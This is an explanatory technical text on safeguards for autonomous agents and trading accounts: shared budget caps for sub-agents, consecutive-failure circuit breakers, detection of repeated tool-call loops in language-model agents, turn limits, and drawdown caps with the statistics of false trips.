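A budget is harder to enforce when an agent delegates work to sub-agents that run at the same time. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, and the software estimated 31 beforehand. In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the shared total before its call and added the cost afterwards. All three checked while the total was still zero, so they all made their calls and together spent 69 units. Khan compared this version with four more careful ones, running each 30 times.

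| Version | Cap | Calls made | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Cap divided into three | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Cap divided into three | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the total and reserve money. If three sub-agents share a cap of 60 units and the first reserves 31, the remaining 29 are too few for either of the others. Dividing the cap equally also prevents overspending, but each sub-agent then receives only 20 units and cannot make a single call.

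Only the Python lock and the divided cap of 60 units were tested under conditions where overspending was possible. With a cap of 100, even the faulty version would have stayed within budget. The Rust version used a shorter prompt that cost one unit per call, so it could not have overspent either.

The faulty version exceeded its cap by only 15%, but the excess grows with the number of sub-agents. Twenty of them could spend 460 units against the same cap of 60. Khan's software is designed to prevent this mistake. It is written in Rust, and the compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to a sub-agent.

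Trading firms face a similar problem when several programs share an account. The SEC document describes a firm with a limit of $500 million and three sub-accounts, each also limited to $500 million. If two sub-accounts reach $250 million each, the exchange applies the firm-wide limit to all three.

### What reservations cost and where they fail

Cautious cost estimates reserve more money than calls use, which can stop an agent early. Over 5,190 calls, Khan's standard method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5. In one trial with a five-cent cap, the software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest after spending only 4.04 cents. Counting each prompt's tokens exactly reduces reservations to 1.0 to 1.1 times the actual cost, but adds one to two seconds to most calls.

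Reasoning models, which produce hidden text before they answer, can break the guarantee that spending stays under the cap. According to Khan, providers charge for these hidden tokens even though the maximum answer length does not limit them, and they can number 5 to 50 times the visible ones. A call can then cost more than its estimate. Most leading models now reason this way, so the exception is large. Khan recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning and adding the highest possible reasoning cost to each reservation. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million, that adds about 1.5 cents per call.

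The total can also be wrong if the provider reports too little usage. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the true cost, and 666 of them exceeded their cap. When the provider reported only a fifth of the true cost, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138%. Correcting the total against the provider's actual billing after every third call reduced that average to 23%.

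## Consecutive-failure counters

A consecutive-failure counter starts at zero. The software adds one after each failure, resets the count to zero after each success, and trips when the count reaches a chosen number, k. Suppose k is 5 and an agent fails twice, succeeds once and then fails five times. The counter trips on the eighth attempt, because the success reset the count after the first two failures.

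A consecutive-failure counter stores a single number and, unlike a performance floor, needs no estimate of how the system normally performs. The owner has to choose k, the number of failures in a row that triggers a stop, and decide what counts as a failure, which might be a losing day, a rejected order or a call that returns an error.

### The software circuit breaker

Programmers use this counter to protect software from outside services that stop responding. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the pattern. A call to a broken service can hang until a time limit expires, and a program that makes many such calls can run out of memory or connections while it waits. The pattern puts a small piece of code, the breaker, in front of the service. Its three states take their names from electrical circuits, which carry current only when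 closed:

- **Closed:** calls pass through to the service, and the breaker counts failures in a row.
- **Open:** after five failures in a row, in Fowler's example, the breaker rejects every call at once without contacting the service.
- **Half-open:** after a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial call through. A success closes the circuit, and a failure starts another wait.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a more cautious version, which closes the circuit only after several trial calls in a row succeed and can lengthen the wait from seconds to minutes if the fault persists. Unlike a trial call to a price feed, which costs almost nothing, a trial trade puts money at risk, so trading systems need other rules for resuming.

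Some errors are also stronger evidence of a fault than others. Fowler suggests tripping after ten timeouts but only three failed connections, and not counting errors that are part of normal operation. For a trading agent, these would include an order rejected because the market is closed.

Some current libraries measure a failure rate instead of counting failures in a row. Polly, a .NET library, dropped the consecutive counter in version 8, according to its *Migration guide from v7 to v8*. By default, the replacement opens when 10% of calls fail within 30 seconds. Resilience4j, a Java library, opens by default when half of the last 100 calls have failed, then waits 60 seconds and allows ten trial calls, according to its *CircuitBreaker* page. A failure rate can detect a service that fails four times out of five, which a counter with k = 5 might miss.

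These defaults suit busy web services better than agents. Both libraries ignore the failure rate until they have recorded 100 calls, even if every call fails. In the accounting case that Churchill retells, the first 100 calls cost about 330 dollars. Polly's *Circuit breaker resilience strategy* also requires the 100 calls to fall within 30 seconds, so an agent that makes 40 calls an hour would never trip Polly's default breaker. Microsoft (2025) recommends using a service's own logs to choose the minimum number of calls, based on the level of traffic at which the measured failure rate stabilizes.

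### How long a run of failures takes

Suppose each attempt fails with probability q, independently of the others, and let E(j) be the average number of attempts until j failures in a row. To reach j, the system must first reach j − 1 and then make one more attempt. With probability 1 − q that attempt succeeds, and the count starts again from zero. Therefore

E(j) = E(j − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) × E(j)

which rearranges to E(j) = (E(j − 1) + 1) / q. Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qᵏ for k failures in a row, or

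E(k) = (q⁻ᵏ − 1) / (1 − q)

A strategy that loses half its trades has q = 0.5. With k = 3, the average wait is (8 − 1) / 0.5 = 14 trades, so a program that makes ten trades a day would stop every day or two even when it was working normally. Raising k to 5 extends the wait to 62 trades, or about six days.

The example account's counter tracks consecutive losing days. In the model of daily returns from the section on single limits, a healthy account loses money on 47.5% of days, and an account whose Sharpe ratio has fallen to −1 loses money on 52.5%. The counter trips on average every 77 days (about 3.3 times a year) in the healthy account and every 51 days (about 5 times a year) in the failing one. Trips are about 1.5 times as frequent in the failing account, so a trip is no better evidence of failure than a trip of the 3% daily loss limit.

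If an agent fails 5% of its tasks, five failures in a row occur by chance about once in 3.4 million tasks. If a fault then makes every task fail, the counter trips after five tasks. But if the fault raises the failure rate only to 15%, the counter takes an average of about 15,500 tasks to trip.

| What the counter counts (k = 5) | Average wait, healthy | Average wait, faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Losing days, 47.5% rising to 52.5% | 77 days | 51 days |
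| Failed tasks, 5% rising to 15% | 3.4 million tasks | 15,500 tasks |
| Failed tasks, 5% rising to 100% | 3.4 million tasks | 5 tasks |

The counter works well for operations that rarely fail but keep failing once they start, such as data feed calls, logins and broker connections. It works badly for trading results, because healthy and failing strategies both win and lose often.

A consecutive-failure counter also ignores the size of losses, so it can repeatedly stop a profitable strategy while almost never stopping a losing one. A strategy that loses one dollar on 60% of its trades and gains two dollars on the rest earns an average of 20 cents a trade, but it would reach a limit of five straight losses about once every 30 trades. A strategy that gains one dollar on 90% of its trades and loses 15 dollars on the rest loses an average of 60 cents a trade, but it would reach that limit only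 about once every 111,000 trades.

### When failures come in clusters

The formula assumes that one failure doesn't change the chance of the next, which is often untrue. A website outage can make several of an agent's tasks fail in a row. Losing days can cluster too, for example if the account holds assets whose prices react slowly to news.

To include this effect, let r be the chance of a failure just after a failure, and a the chance of a failure just after a success. Starting after a success, the average wait for k failures in a row becomes

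[1/a + (1 − rᵏ⁻¹) / (1 − r)] / rᵏ⁻¹

When a and r both equal q, this is the same as the earlier formula.

Suppose the healthy example account still loses money on 47.5% of days overall, but on 55% of days after a loss and 40.7% of days after a gain. The average wait falls from 77 days to 49, slightly shorter than the 51 days for a failing account with independent days, so an owner who ignored the clustering could mistake the healthy account for a failing one. If losses instead tend to alternate with gains, with only a 40% chance of a loss after a losing day, the healthy account's average wait rises to about 135 days.

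Clustering has a much larger effect when failures are rare. If an agent still fails 5% of its tasks overall, but half of its failures are followed by another, five failures in a row occur about once in 640 tasks instead of once in 3.4 million. At an overall failure rate of 15%, the wait falls from 15,500 tasks to about 210. The counter therefore detects a rise to 15% much sooner, but false trips at 5% are only three times as rare as correct trips at 15%. Before relying on the simple formula, an owner should use old logs to estimate r, the share of failures that are followed by another.

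### When one success clears the count

Suppose an agent's attempts to place an order all fail, but between attempts it successfully checks the current time. A counter shared by all the agent's tools never gets past one, because each success resets it. Microsoft warns of a related problem in its description of the circuit breaker pattern: when one breaker covers several independent providers, the working ones hide the broken one. A separate counter for each tool solves the problem in this example, but not when a single tool repeatedly fails four times and then succeeds once.

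Replacing the full reset with a slow decay handles that pattern. In one such rule, each failure adds 1, each success subtracts 0.1, the count never goes below zero, and the rule trips at 5. For the tool that fails four times out of five, the count reaches 4, drops to 3.9 and passes 5 on the seventh call. The rule is a simple form of CUSUM, applied to failures instead of returns. In the long run, the count rises if more than about 9% of attempts fail and falls if fewer do, so 0.1 is reasonable for separating a 5% failure rate from a 15% one. For independent tasks, the rules compare as follows.

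| Rule | Tasks per false trip (5% fail) | Tasks until detection (15% fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Five failures in a row | 3.4 million | 15,500 |
| Three failures in a row | 8,400 | 350 |
| Decaying counter, trips at 5 | 6,500 | 70 |

The decaying counter detects the partial fault about five times as fast as a counter that trips after three failures in a row, with a similar rate of false trips. If every task starts to fail, it still trips within five tasks. It helps little with the example account's losing days, because rates of 47.5% and 52.5% are too close for any short count to distinguish.

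Brooker (2022) describes the same idea for retries. Each successful call adds a tenth of a token, and each retry uses a whole one. A program can retry freely while failures are rare, but when most calls fail, it soon has almost no retries left.

A failure counter can recover with time instead of resetting after a success. Coplien (1995), in *leaky bucket*, describes a counter from AT&T's telephone equipment that falls by one with each fault and slowly rises back to its starting value. For one type of memory, the equipment took a module out of service at the first fault, tested it and put it back. It left the module running through the next three faults, then removed it permanently at the fifth if all five fell within the time window. Trivial successes can't reset this kind of counter, but a healthy system that handles many tasks can still trip it. For example, an agent that runs 200 tasks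 an hour with a 5% failure rate has ten failures an hour, so it would soon trip a counter that recovers by two an hour.

Microsoft's breaker uses a simpler rule, resetting its failure count to zero at regular intervals. Like a daily loss limit, it can miss a series of failures that spans a reset.

### Agents that loop without an error

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, distinguish explicit failures, such as timeouts and invalid arguments, from implicit ones, such as repeated actions and lack of progress. A failure counter covers only explicit failures, so it misses many of the ways a language-model agent can get stuck without producing an error.

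*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies one implicit failure, the loop, which it defines as a repeated tool call with the same arguments and the same result. In its example, an agent has to find servers on a grid and mark each one as visited. The agent searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found, so it gets the same coordinates each time. Every call succeeds, so a failure counter stays at zero.

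The agent looped more often when its history was shortened, as many agents do to fit long tasks into a model's input. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when it had to summarise older steps. To test whether missing records caused this, Chen and colleagues deleted the latest tool call from 300 saved histories. The model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

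Across six models, an average of 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Difficult tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so stopping a loop won't necessarily make the task succeed. When Chen and colleagues added code that blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.3%. The model still generated a repeated call in about 71% of tasks. A loop detector therefore mostly saves money and time.

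Repeats also cluster strongly in certain runs. Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 repeated calls on average, while 42.7% of all its runs contained none. If the same number of repeats had been spread at random over all the steps, only a few percent of runs would have had none. This clustering helps a detector, because a run that has begun to loop usually produces several more repeats that the detector can count.

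### Counting repeated calls

The usual remedy is to count identical calls instead of errors. The software makes a fingerprint from each call's tool name and arguments, then compares it with earlier fingerprints. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps the last 20 fingerprints and detects a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added the check after their limits on total steps proved too coarse.

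Some detectors require the identical calls to be consecutive. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, used such a detector in the software around their agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found three or more identical calls on consecutive turns in 12.4% of one model's test samples. A streak has the same weakness as a failure counter, since one different call ends it. An agent that alternates between two calls, each of which undoes the other, never builds a streak.

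A moving window catches this alternation, but it can also flag useful work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) formally defines a loop as any call repeated within the last W calls. By that definition, an agent is looping if it reads a file, edits it and reads it again to check the edit. Comparing results as well as calls avoids this mistake, because the second reading returns different text.

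OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a detector of this kind. It keeps the last 30 calls, warns after 10 repeats and blocks the pattern after 20 if the results are also identical. It also checks for two alternating calls. For commands, it ignores details that change every time, such as the running time. The detector is off by default because OpenClaw's developers consider it rarely necessary for the strongest models. A narrower check, which is on by default, runs just after the software has shortened the agent's history, when Chen and colleagues' results suggest loops are most likely. It stops the agent after three identical calls with identical results.

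No definition of progress fits every tool. A trading agent that checks every minute whether its order has filled may see "pending" twenty times while behaving correctly. An agent stuck requesting the latest price gets a new number each time, so a detector that compares results counts every call as progress. The owner can handle such tools separately, for example by limiting how long the agent may wait for an order to fill and how many times it may request a price without acting.

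An agent can also repeat itself in different words. George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested cycle detectors on 1,575 runs of a stock-market application in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*. Looking for repeated sequences of calls gave an F1 score of 0.08, where 1 would mean no missed cycles and no false alarms. Comparing the meaning of the generated text gave 0.28, and combining the two methods gave 0.72. The combined detector still missed 14% of the cycles, and 38% of its alarms were false, which is too many for a rule that shuts an agent down.

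A warning is a better first response than a halt when false alarms are this common. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for genetic data whose software detected repeated calls and prompted the model to write its summary instead. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and a limit on the number of calls stopped the other two. The sample is small. The agent had also usually finished its work before the loop began, so a warning may help less when an agent is stuck halfway.

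Other agents make no progress without repeating an action. Pan's *Agent Circuit Breakers* suggests making the agent report its progress every few steps and stopping it if, for example, its next goal is the same three times in a row. These reports come from the model that may be stuck, so an outside measure, such as the number of software tests that pass, is safer where one exists.

### Turn limits and the loops they miss

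A turn limit ends a task after a fixed number of steps. It acts late, but it doesn't depend on recognising a pattern in what the agent does. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked two agents to relay each other's messages, and the agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days. The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 90 cents at 15 dollars per million. Almost any daily spending limit would have allowed it, and a consecutive-failure counter might have too, because the agents could keep replying without a failed call. A limit of 50 turns would have ended it.

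Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for missing limits in the source code of 6,549 agent projects. Their tool, IAL-Scan (short for "infinite agentic loop"), reads Python code without running it. It maps which steps can lead to which others and finds cycles that can keep making paid calls or enlarging the agent's history. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. The scan produced 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. The researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects.

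The researchers confirmed a case only if the repeated path lacked an effective bound, so the more informative result is where the 68 confirmed cases lacked one. Retries accounted for 17 cases, repeated tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents for 14. One case was in an example assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for "a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. An empty answer isn't an error, so a failure counter would have helped only if the developers had set it to count empty answers as failures.

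Only 0.7% of the scanned projects were affected, and the findings are loops that could happen, not recorded incidents. The true share is probably higher because IAL-Scan missed at least seven cases, supports only eight agent frameworks, and leaves out loops that appear only when the model runs, such as the repeated server search.

Most of the frameworks offer turn limits, but developers can leave them out or put them in the wrong place. Suppose an agent is allowed 20 turns for each answer, and a second program checks the answer and sends the agent back if it is poor. If the checker rejects 100 answers, the agent can take 2,000 turns without exceeding its limit. The limit has to count turns across the whole task, including every retry and every agent the task calls.

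## Drawdown caps

A drawdown cap has no daily reset, and one good day doesn't clear it. If V(t) is the account's value at time t, the high-water mark M(t) and the drawdown d(t) are

M(t) = the largest value of V up to time t

d(t) = (M(t) − V(t)) / M(t)

The example account's cap trips when d(t) reaches 15%, or equivalently when V(t) falls to 0.85 × M(t). This level is the account's floor, which rises with each new high and never falls.

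*On a Convex Measure of Drawdown Risk* (Goldberg and Mahmoud, 2014) describes why investors who trade with borrowed money watch drawdowns closely. After a steep fall they may be unable to renew their funding, so they have to sell at low prices and then miss the recovery. A cap that trips earlier lets the owner sell before that happens, but it can also make the owner sell low and miss the recovery if it trips just before prices rise.

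### Fixed and trailing floors

Some owners measure the floor from the starting capital, as in the total loss limit described earlier. A 15% cap of that kind has a fixed floor of 85,000 dollars, whereas the example account's floor trails the high-water mark. Suppose the account has these values at the end of each month:

| Month | Value ($) | High-water mark ($) | Trailing floor ($) | Drawdown | Trips |
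|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 108,000 | 108,000 | 91,800 | 0% | – |
| 2 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 102,000 | 0% | – |
| 3 | 111,000 | 120,000 | 102,000 | 7.5% | – |
| 4 | 101,500 | 120,000 | 102,000 | 15.4% | Trailing cap |
| 5 | 96,000 | 120,000 | 102,000 | 20.0% | – |
| 6 | 84,500 | 120,000 | 102,000 | 29.6% | Fixed cap |

The trailing cap trips in month 4, when the account is still 1,500 dollars in profit. Under the fixed cap, the account would trade for two more months and lose another 17,000 dollars. A fixed cap protects most of the owner's deposit, while a trailing cap also protects most of the profit. If both use the same percentage, the fixed cap can never trip first, because the high-water mark is never below the starting capital.

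### Shrinking positions before the cap

A system can also reduce its positions gradually as the account approaches the floor. The cushion is the amount the account can still lose before it reaches the floor, V − 0.85 × M. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns* (Grossman and Zhou, 1993) studies an investor who never wants to lose more than a fixed percentage of their highest wealth so far. Under a standard assumption about the investor's attitude to risk, the best policy is to keep the risky position proportional to the cushion. Portfolio insurance, an older method, is similar but uses a fixed floor.

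Grossman and Zhou's investor adjusts the position continuously, whereas a real system adjusts it at intervals, and prices can jump in between. Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, showed that the policy can then lose its advantage in long-run growth. Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, worked out which positions remain safe. A position keeps the account within its cap if, and only if, the worst possible loss before the next adjustment is no larger than the cushion. For an account that buys a single asset, this means

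largest safe position = (V − 0.85 × M) / (g + c)

Here g is the largest possible fall in price before the next adjustment, and c is the trading cost per dollar. If g is 20%, costs are zero and the high-water mark stays at 100,000 dollars, the limits are:

| Account value ($) | Drawdown | Cushion ($) | Largest safe position ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 15,000 | 75,000 |
| 95,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 50,000 |
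| 90,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 86,000 | 14% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 85,000 | 15% | 0 | 0 |

A sudden 20% fall from the first row costs 15,000 dollars and leaves the account exactly at its floor. A 30% fall costs 22,500 dollars and breaks the cap, so the guarantee holds only if no sudden fall exceeds the estimate of g. The method also slows recovery. At a 14% drawdown, a 10% rise in the asset earns the account only 500 dollars.

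Hsieh tested the method on simulated returns drawn from the daily records of a US stock fund and a Treasury bond fund from January 2015 to July 2026. The method earned more on average than the best fixed allocation at every cap tested, from 5% to 60%. However, the fixed allocation had to stay within the cap even if every day was as bad as the worst in the record. With a 15% cap, a 252-day horizon and a worst fall of 20%, this requirement would limit the example account to a position of about 320 dollars. A harder test would compare the method with an account that keeps its full position until an ordinary cap trips. The simulation couldn't produce a day worse than the worst in the record, so it never tested what happens when the estimate of g is too low.

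### How far healthy accounts fall

To choose a percentage for the cap, the owner needs to know how far a healthy account falls by chance. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, use Brownian motion, a continuous-time version of the earlier model of daily returns:

change in profit = μ × dt + σ × dW

Here dt is a short time interval and dW is a normally distributed random amount with variance dt. Rej and colleagues measure profit in units of annual volatility, so σ equals 1 and μ equals the Sharpe ratio. The example account has an annual volatility of 16%, so its 15% cap is 15 / 16 = 0.94 units.

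They then consider the drawdown in progress on the last day of a ten-year record. If SR is the Sharpe ratio, there is a 5% chance that this drawdown is deeper than

1.50 / SR annual volatilities

and a 5% chance that it has lasted longer than

2.14 / SR² years

A healthy example account would therefore have a 5% chance of being more than 24% below its high, and a 5% chance of having gone more than about two years without a new high. With a Sharpe ratio of 2, the figures would be 12% and about six months. With a ratio of 0.5, the second formula gives 8.6 years, which is slightly too long because the record lasts only ten years, and Rej and colleagues put the correct figure at about seven.

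In a long record, the chance that the current drawdown exceeds d volatilities is close to e^(−2 × SR × d). The 1.50 comes from setting this chance to 5%, which gives d = 1.50 / SR. By the same formula, a healthy example account without a cap would spend about 15% of its time more than 15% below its high.

A drawdown beyond these values can mean bad luck, a Sharpe ratio lower than the owner believed, or returns that don't fit the model. The test can't distinguish bad luck from a lower ratio, but it shows how far the owner would have to revise the estimate. In the example account, a 32% drawdown is 2 volatilities deep, which is the 5% value for a Sharpe ratio of 1.50 / 2 = 0.75.

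A cap trips at the first drawdown that is deep enough, so its false trips depend on the deepest drawdown over the whole period. Landolfi simulated this maximum, along with the largest fall below the starting value, which is what matters for a fixed floor. For a Sharpe ratio of 1 and the example account's volatility, the results are:

| Time running | Fall from the high: median | Fall from the high: one account in ten exceeds | Fall from the start: median | Fall from the start: one account in ten exceeds |
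|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12% | 21% | 4% | 15% |
| 2 years | 16% | 27% | 5% | 17% |
| 3 years | 19% | 30% | 5% | 18% |
| 5 years | 22% | 35% | 5% | 18% |

The median maximum drawdown is 0.77 volatilities in one year and 1.01 in two. The example account's cap is at 0.94, so it is more likely than not to stop a healthy account within two years. If the software checks the cap at each close, the modeled chance of a stop is about 32% in the first year and 58% within two. These figures come from adding daily returns, and compounding them instead lowers the two-year chance to about 52%.

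A strategy with a higher Sharpe ratio is less likely to hit a given drawdown cap. With a Sharpe ratio of 2, the median drawdown over two years is 12%, and one account in ten exceeds 18%. With a ratio of 0.5, the median is 20%, and one account in ten exceeds 34%.

A fixed floor stops healthy accounts much less often than a trailing cap does. About one healthy account in ten falls 15% below its starting capital in the first year, and the share rises only slightly after that, because most healthy accounts are well above their starting value by then. *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes* (Landriault, Li and Zhang, 2014) gives formulas for the long run. A trailing cap is certain to trip eventually, however high the Sharpe ratio, whereas a fixed floor 0.94 volatilities below the starting capital has only a 15% chance of ever stopping a healthy account.

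### Crashes, streaks and an uncertain Sharpe ratio

Landolfi also simulated three trading styles that have more extreme days than the normal model and clusters of calm and turbulent days. All three have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the same daily volatility. A further simulation kept normal returns but made the Sharpe ratio uncertain. Converted to the example account, the results over three years are:

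| Returns | Maximum drawdown: median | Maximum drawdown: one in ten exceeds | Longest wait for a new high: one in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and independent | 19% | 30% | 1.8 years |
| Trend-following | 20% | 32% | 2.0 years |
| Short-volatility | 17% | 40% | 1.6 years |
| Market-neutral | 19% | 32% | 1.9 years |
| Normal, uncertain Sharpe ratio | 19% | 37% | 2.4 years |

Short-volatility strategies have small, frequent gains and occasional large losses. Their typical drawdown is shallower than in the normal model, but their worst drawdowns are about a third deeper, so an owner who sets a cap from a few quiet years will probably set it too tight. Trend-following strategies have many small losses and a few large gains. Their drawdowns are about as deep as in the normal model but last longer. Each style combines several features, so the simulation can't show how much of the difference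 comes from extreme days and how much from clustering. Landolfi also based the simulation's settings on published research and did not fit them to particular funds.

Uncertainty about the Sharpe ratio has a broader effect. In the last row, the owner believes the ratio is 1, but the true value varies across accounts as much as an estimate from three years of data would. This makes the one-in-ten drawdown about a quarter deeper. It affects fixed floors more, where the one-in-ten fall from starting capital rises from 17% to 26%. Some of these accounts have a negative true ratio, so stopping them is not really a mistake.

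Streaks of gains and losses can matter even more. Landolfi's simulations model long-lasting persistence with an exponent H, and the spread of results over T days grows in proportion to Tᴴ. Independent returns have H = 0.5, which gives the usual square-root rule for converting daily volatility to annual. The one-in-ten drawdown over three years is twice as deep at H = 0.6 as at H = 0.5, and four times as deep at H = 0.7.

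Nearly all of this increase comes from converting daily volatility to annual volatility. If gains and losses persist, multiplying daily volatility by √252 understates annual volatility, and a cap based on the result is too tight. When Landolfi gave the simulated accounts equal volatility over three years instead of one day, drawdowns at H = 0.6 were 28% shallower than with independent returns. Three years of daily data are not enough to estimate H well, so Landolfi recommends testing a cap at several values of H, such as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. An owner can also roughly check the conversion by comparing the volatility of quarterly returns with √63 times the daily figure, since a quarter has about 63 trading days.

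Large drawdowns are more likely in simulations based on real returns than in those that assume normal, independent returns. *Drawdowns* (Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020) calculates the chance of reaching a given drawdown under different kinds of returns. According to LeCompte's summary in *Maximum Drawdown as Portfolio/Strategy Performance Metric*, a strategy with 10% volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 43% chance of a 20% drawdown within ten years if its monthly returns are normal and independent, and a 55% chance if they are based on the US stock market since 1926. A correlation of only 0.1 between one month's return and the next raises the chance of a drawdown about as much as lowering the Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 0.4.

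### Caps that widen with time

A constant drawdown cap produces more and more false trips over time. The chance that a healthy account is more than 15% below its high on a given day is about the same in year five as in year two, but the chance that it has fallen that far at least once keeps growing. LeCompte's summary of the work by Van Hemert and colleagues recommends a cap that allows deeper drawdowns over time.

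For the example account, Landolfi's one-in-ten values would give a cap of 21% in the first year, 27% in the second, 30% in the third and 35% by the fifth. These caps would stop somewhat more than 10% of healthy accounts by a given date, because some would trip the tighter caps of earlier years and never reach the later ones.

The drawback is that a fault in the fifth year can cost 35% of the account's highest value before the cap trips. LeCompte adds that investors may find it hard to accept ever deeper losses. A milder action makes false trips less costly. In one example from the summary, the rule halves the investment when the drawdown crosses the threshold and restores it once the account has recovered half the loss.

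### The triple penance rule

An owner who keeps a strategy running through a drawdown also needs to know how long a recovery might take. In *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, Bailey and López de Prado found that, under standard assumptions, recovery takes three times as long as the fall.

The result follows from the normal model. After t years, total profit has an average of μt and a standard deviation of σ√t, so only 5% of accounts have a result below

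Q(t) = μt − 1.645 × σ√t

Q falls at first because the second term grows faster than the average gain, then rises once the average gain grows faster. It reaches its lowest point at t = (1.645σ / 2μ)² and returns to zero at t = (1.645σ / μ)², which is four times as late. The recovery therefore takes three times as long as the fall, whatever the Sharpe ratio. Replacing 5% with another percentage changes 1.645 but not this three-to-one ratio.

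For the healthy example account, Q reaches its lowest point of −10.8% after about eight months and returns to zero after 2.7 years. In Landolfi's simulations, a drawdown cap of 10.8% would falsely trip on more than half of healthy accounts within a year. The rate is well above 5% because Q gives the 5% result for each date separately, whereas a cap can trip on any date and measures the fall from the latest high.

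The triple penance rule assumes independent, normally distributed returns with a positive average. *A set of functions for Triple Penance Rule*, an R implementation, extends the calculation to correlated returns but gives no result if the average is negative, because a losing strategy has no expected recovery. The owner can therefore use the rule to estimate how long to wait for a profitable strategy to recover, but not to decide whether the strategy is profitable.

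If each return tends to resemble the one before it, losses come in streaks and drawdowns become deeper. Over long periods, the lowest point of Q is deeper by a factor of roughly (1 + φ) / (1 − φ), where φ is the correlation between one return and the next. A correlation of 0.1 adds about 22% to the depth, and 0.5 triples it. According to Bailey and López de Prado, people who ignore this effect can underestimate the potential loss of hedge fund strategies by as much as 70%. They also estimate that some funds dismiss more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend to.

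Correlation also changes the ratio of recovery time to fall time. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, reports that the ratio was as low as 1.6 in Bailey and López de Prado's data on hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013. The ratio shrinks because the fall takes longer, and in the model the recovery usually takes longer too, so a low ratio does not by itself support CAIA's conclusion that good managers can recover in a tolerable time. For example, a one-year fall with a 1.6-year recovery has a lower ratio than a six-month fall with a 1.5-year recovery, but it is no better for the owner.

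### What the cap catches, and how late

Repeated daily losses of 2.9%, which a 3% daily limit misses, trip the 15% cap on the sixth day. The cap also detects slower losses, though much later. For noisy returns, Landriault and colleagues give the average time until a cap trips, for an account that starts at its high:

average time in years = (e^(2Sa) − 1 − 2Sa) / (2S²)

S is the Sharpe ratio and a is the cap in annual volatilities. When S is zero, the average time is a². With continuous checking, the example account's volatility gives these averages:

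| Cap | Healthy (S = 1) | No edge (S = 0) | Failing (S = −1) | Healthy ÷ failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 years | 0.39 years | 0.27 years | 2.3 |
| 15% | 1.82 years | 0.88 years | 0.51 years | 3.5 |
| 20% | 4.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.79 years | 5.5 |
| 25% | 9.3 years | 2.4 years | 1.1 years | 8.6 |

As a drawdown cap widens, the time before it trips grows roughly exponentially for a healthy account but only about in proportion to the cap for a failing one. A wider cap therefore has far fewer false trips, and each trip is better evidence of a fault. But it also allows a larger loss and takes longer to detect a fault.

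Even at 15%, the cap is more informative than the daily limit. If the software checks it at each close, the cap stops about 87% of failing accounts within a year, compared with 32% of healthy ones. An owner who thinks the account is equally likely to be healthy or failing should raise the probability of failure to 73% if the cap trips in the first year. If the daily limit trips instead, the probability should rise only to 60%.

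The account's total profit when the cap trips provides further evidence. In the same model, about 71% of healthy accounts are still above their starting capital when the 15% cap trips, compared with 11% of accounts that were failing from the start. The speed of the fall also matters, though the cap takes neither speed nor total profit into account. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, Rej and colleagues found that a drawdown of about 0.95 volatilities, roughly the size of the example account's cap, is very unlikely to take less than two months. If the account falls that far in a few days, the owner should look for a sudden fault or a market shock before blaming ordinary bad luck.

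The cap's main weakness is that it trips late when performance declines slowly. A failing account that starts at its high takes about 130 trading days to trip the 15% cap. If the account is already 8% below its high when it starts to fail, which is the average drawdown of a healthy account without a cap, it still takes about 83 trading days. Milder declines take even longer and are harder to tell from bad luck. An account that loses its edge completely, so that its Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0, trips the cap after nearly 11 months on average. If the ratio only halves, to 0.5, the average is about 15 months, compared with 22 months for a healthy account.

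## Rolling performance floors

A rolling performance floor computes the average return, Sharpe ratio or success rate of the last n results after each new result, and stops the system if the figure is below a minimum. Unlike a drawdown cap, it also works for an agent with no account value, such as one that answers support tickets.

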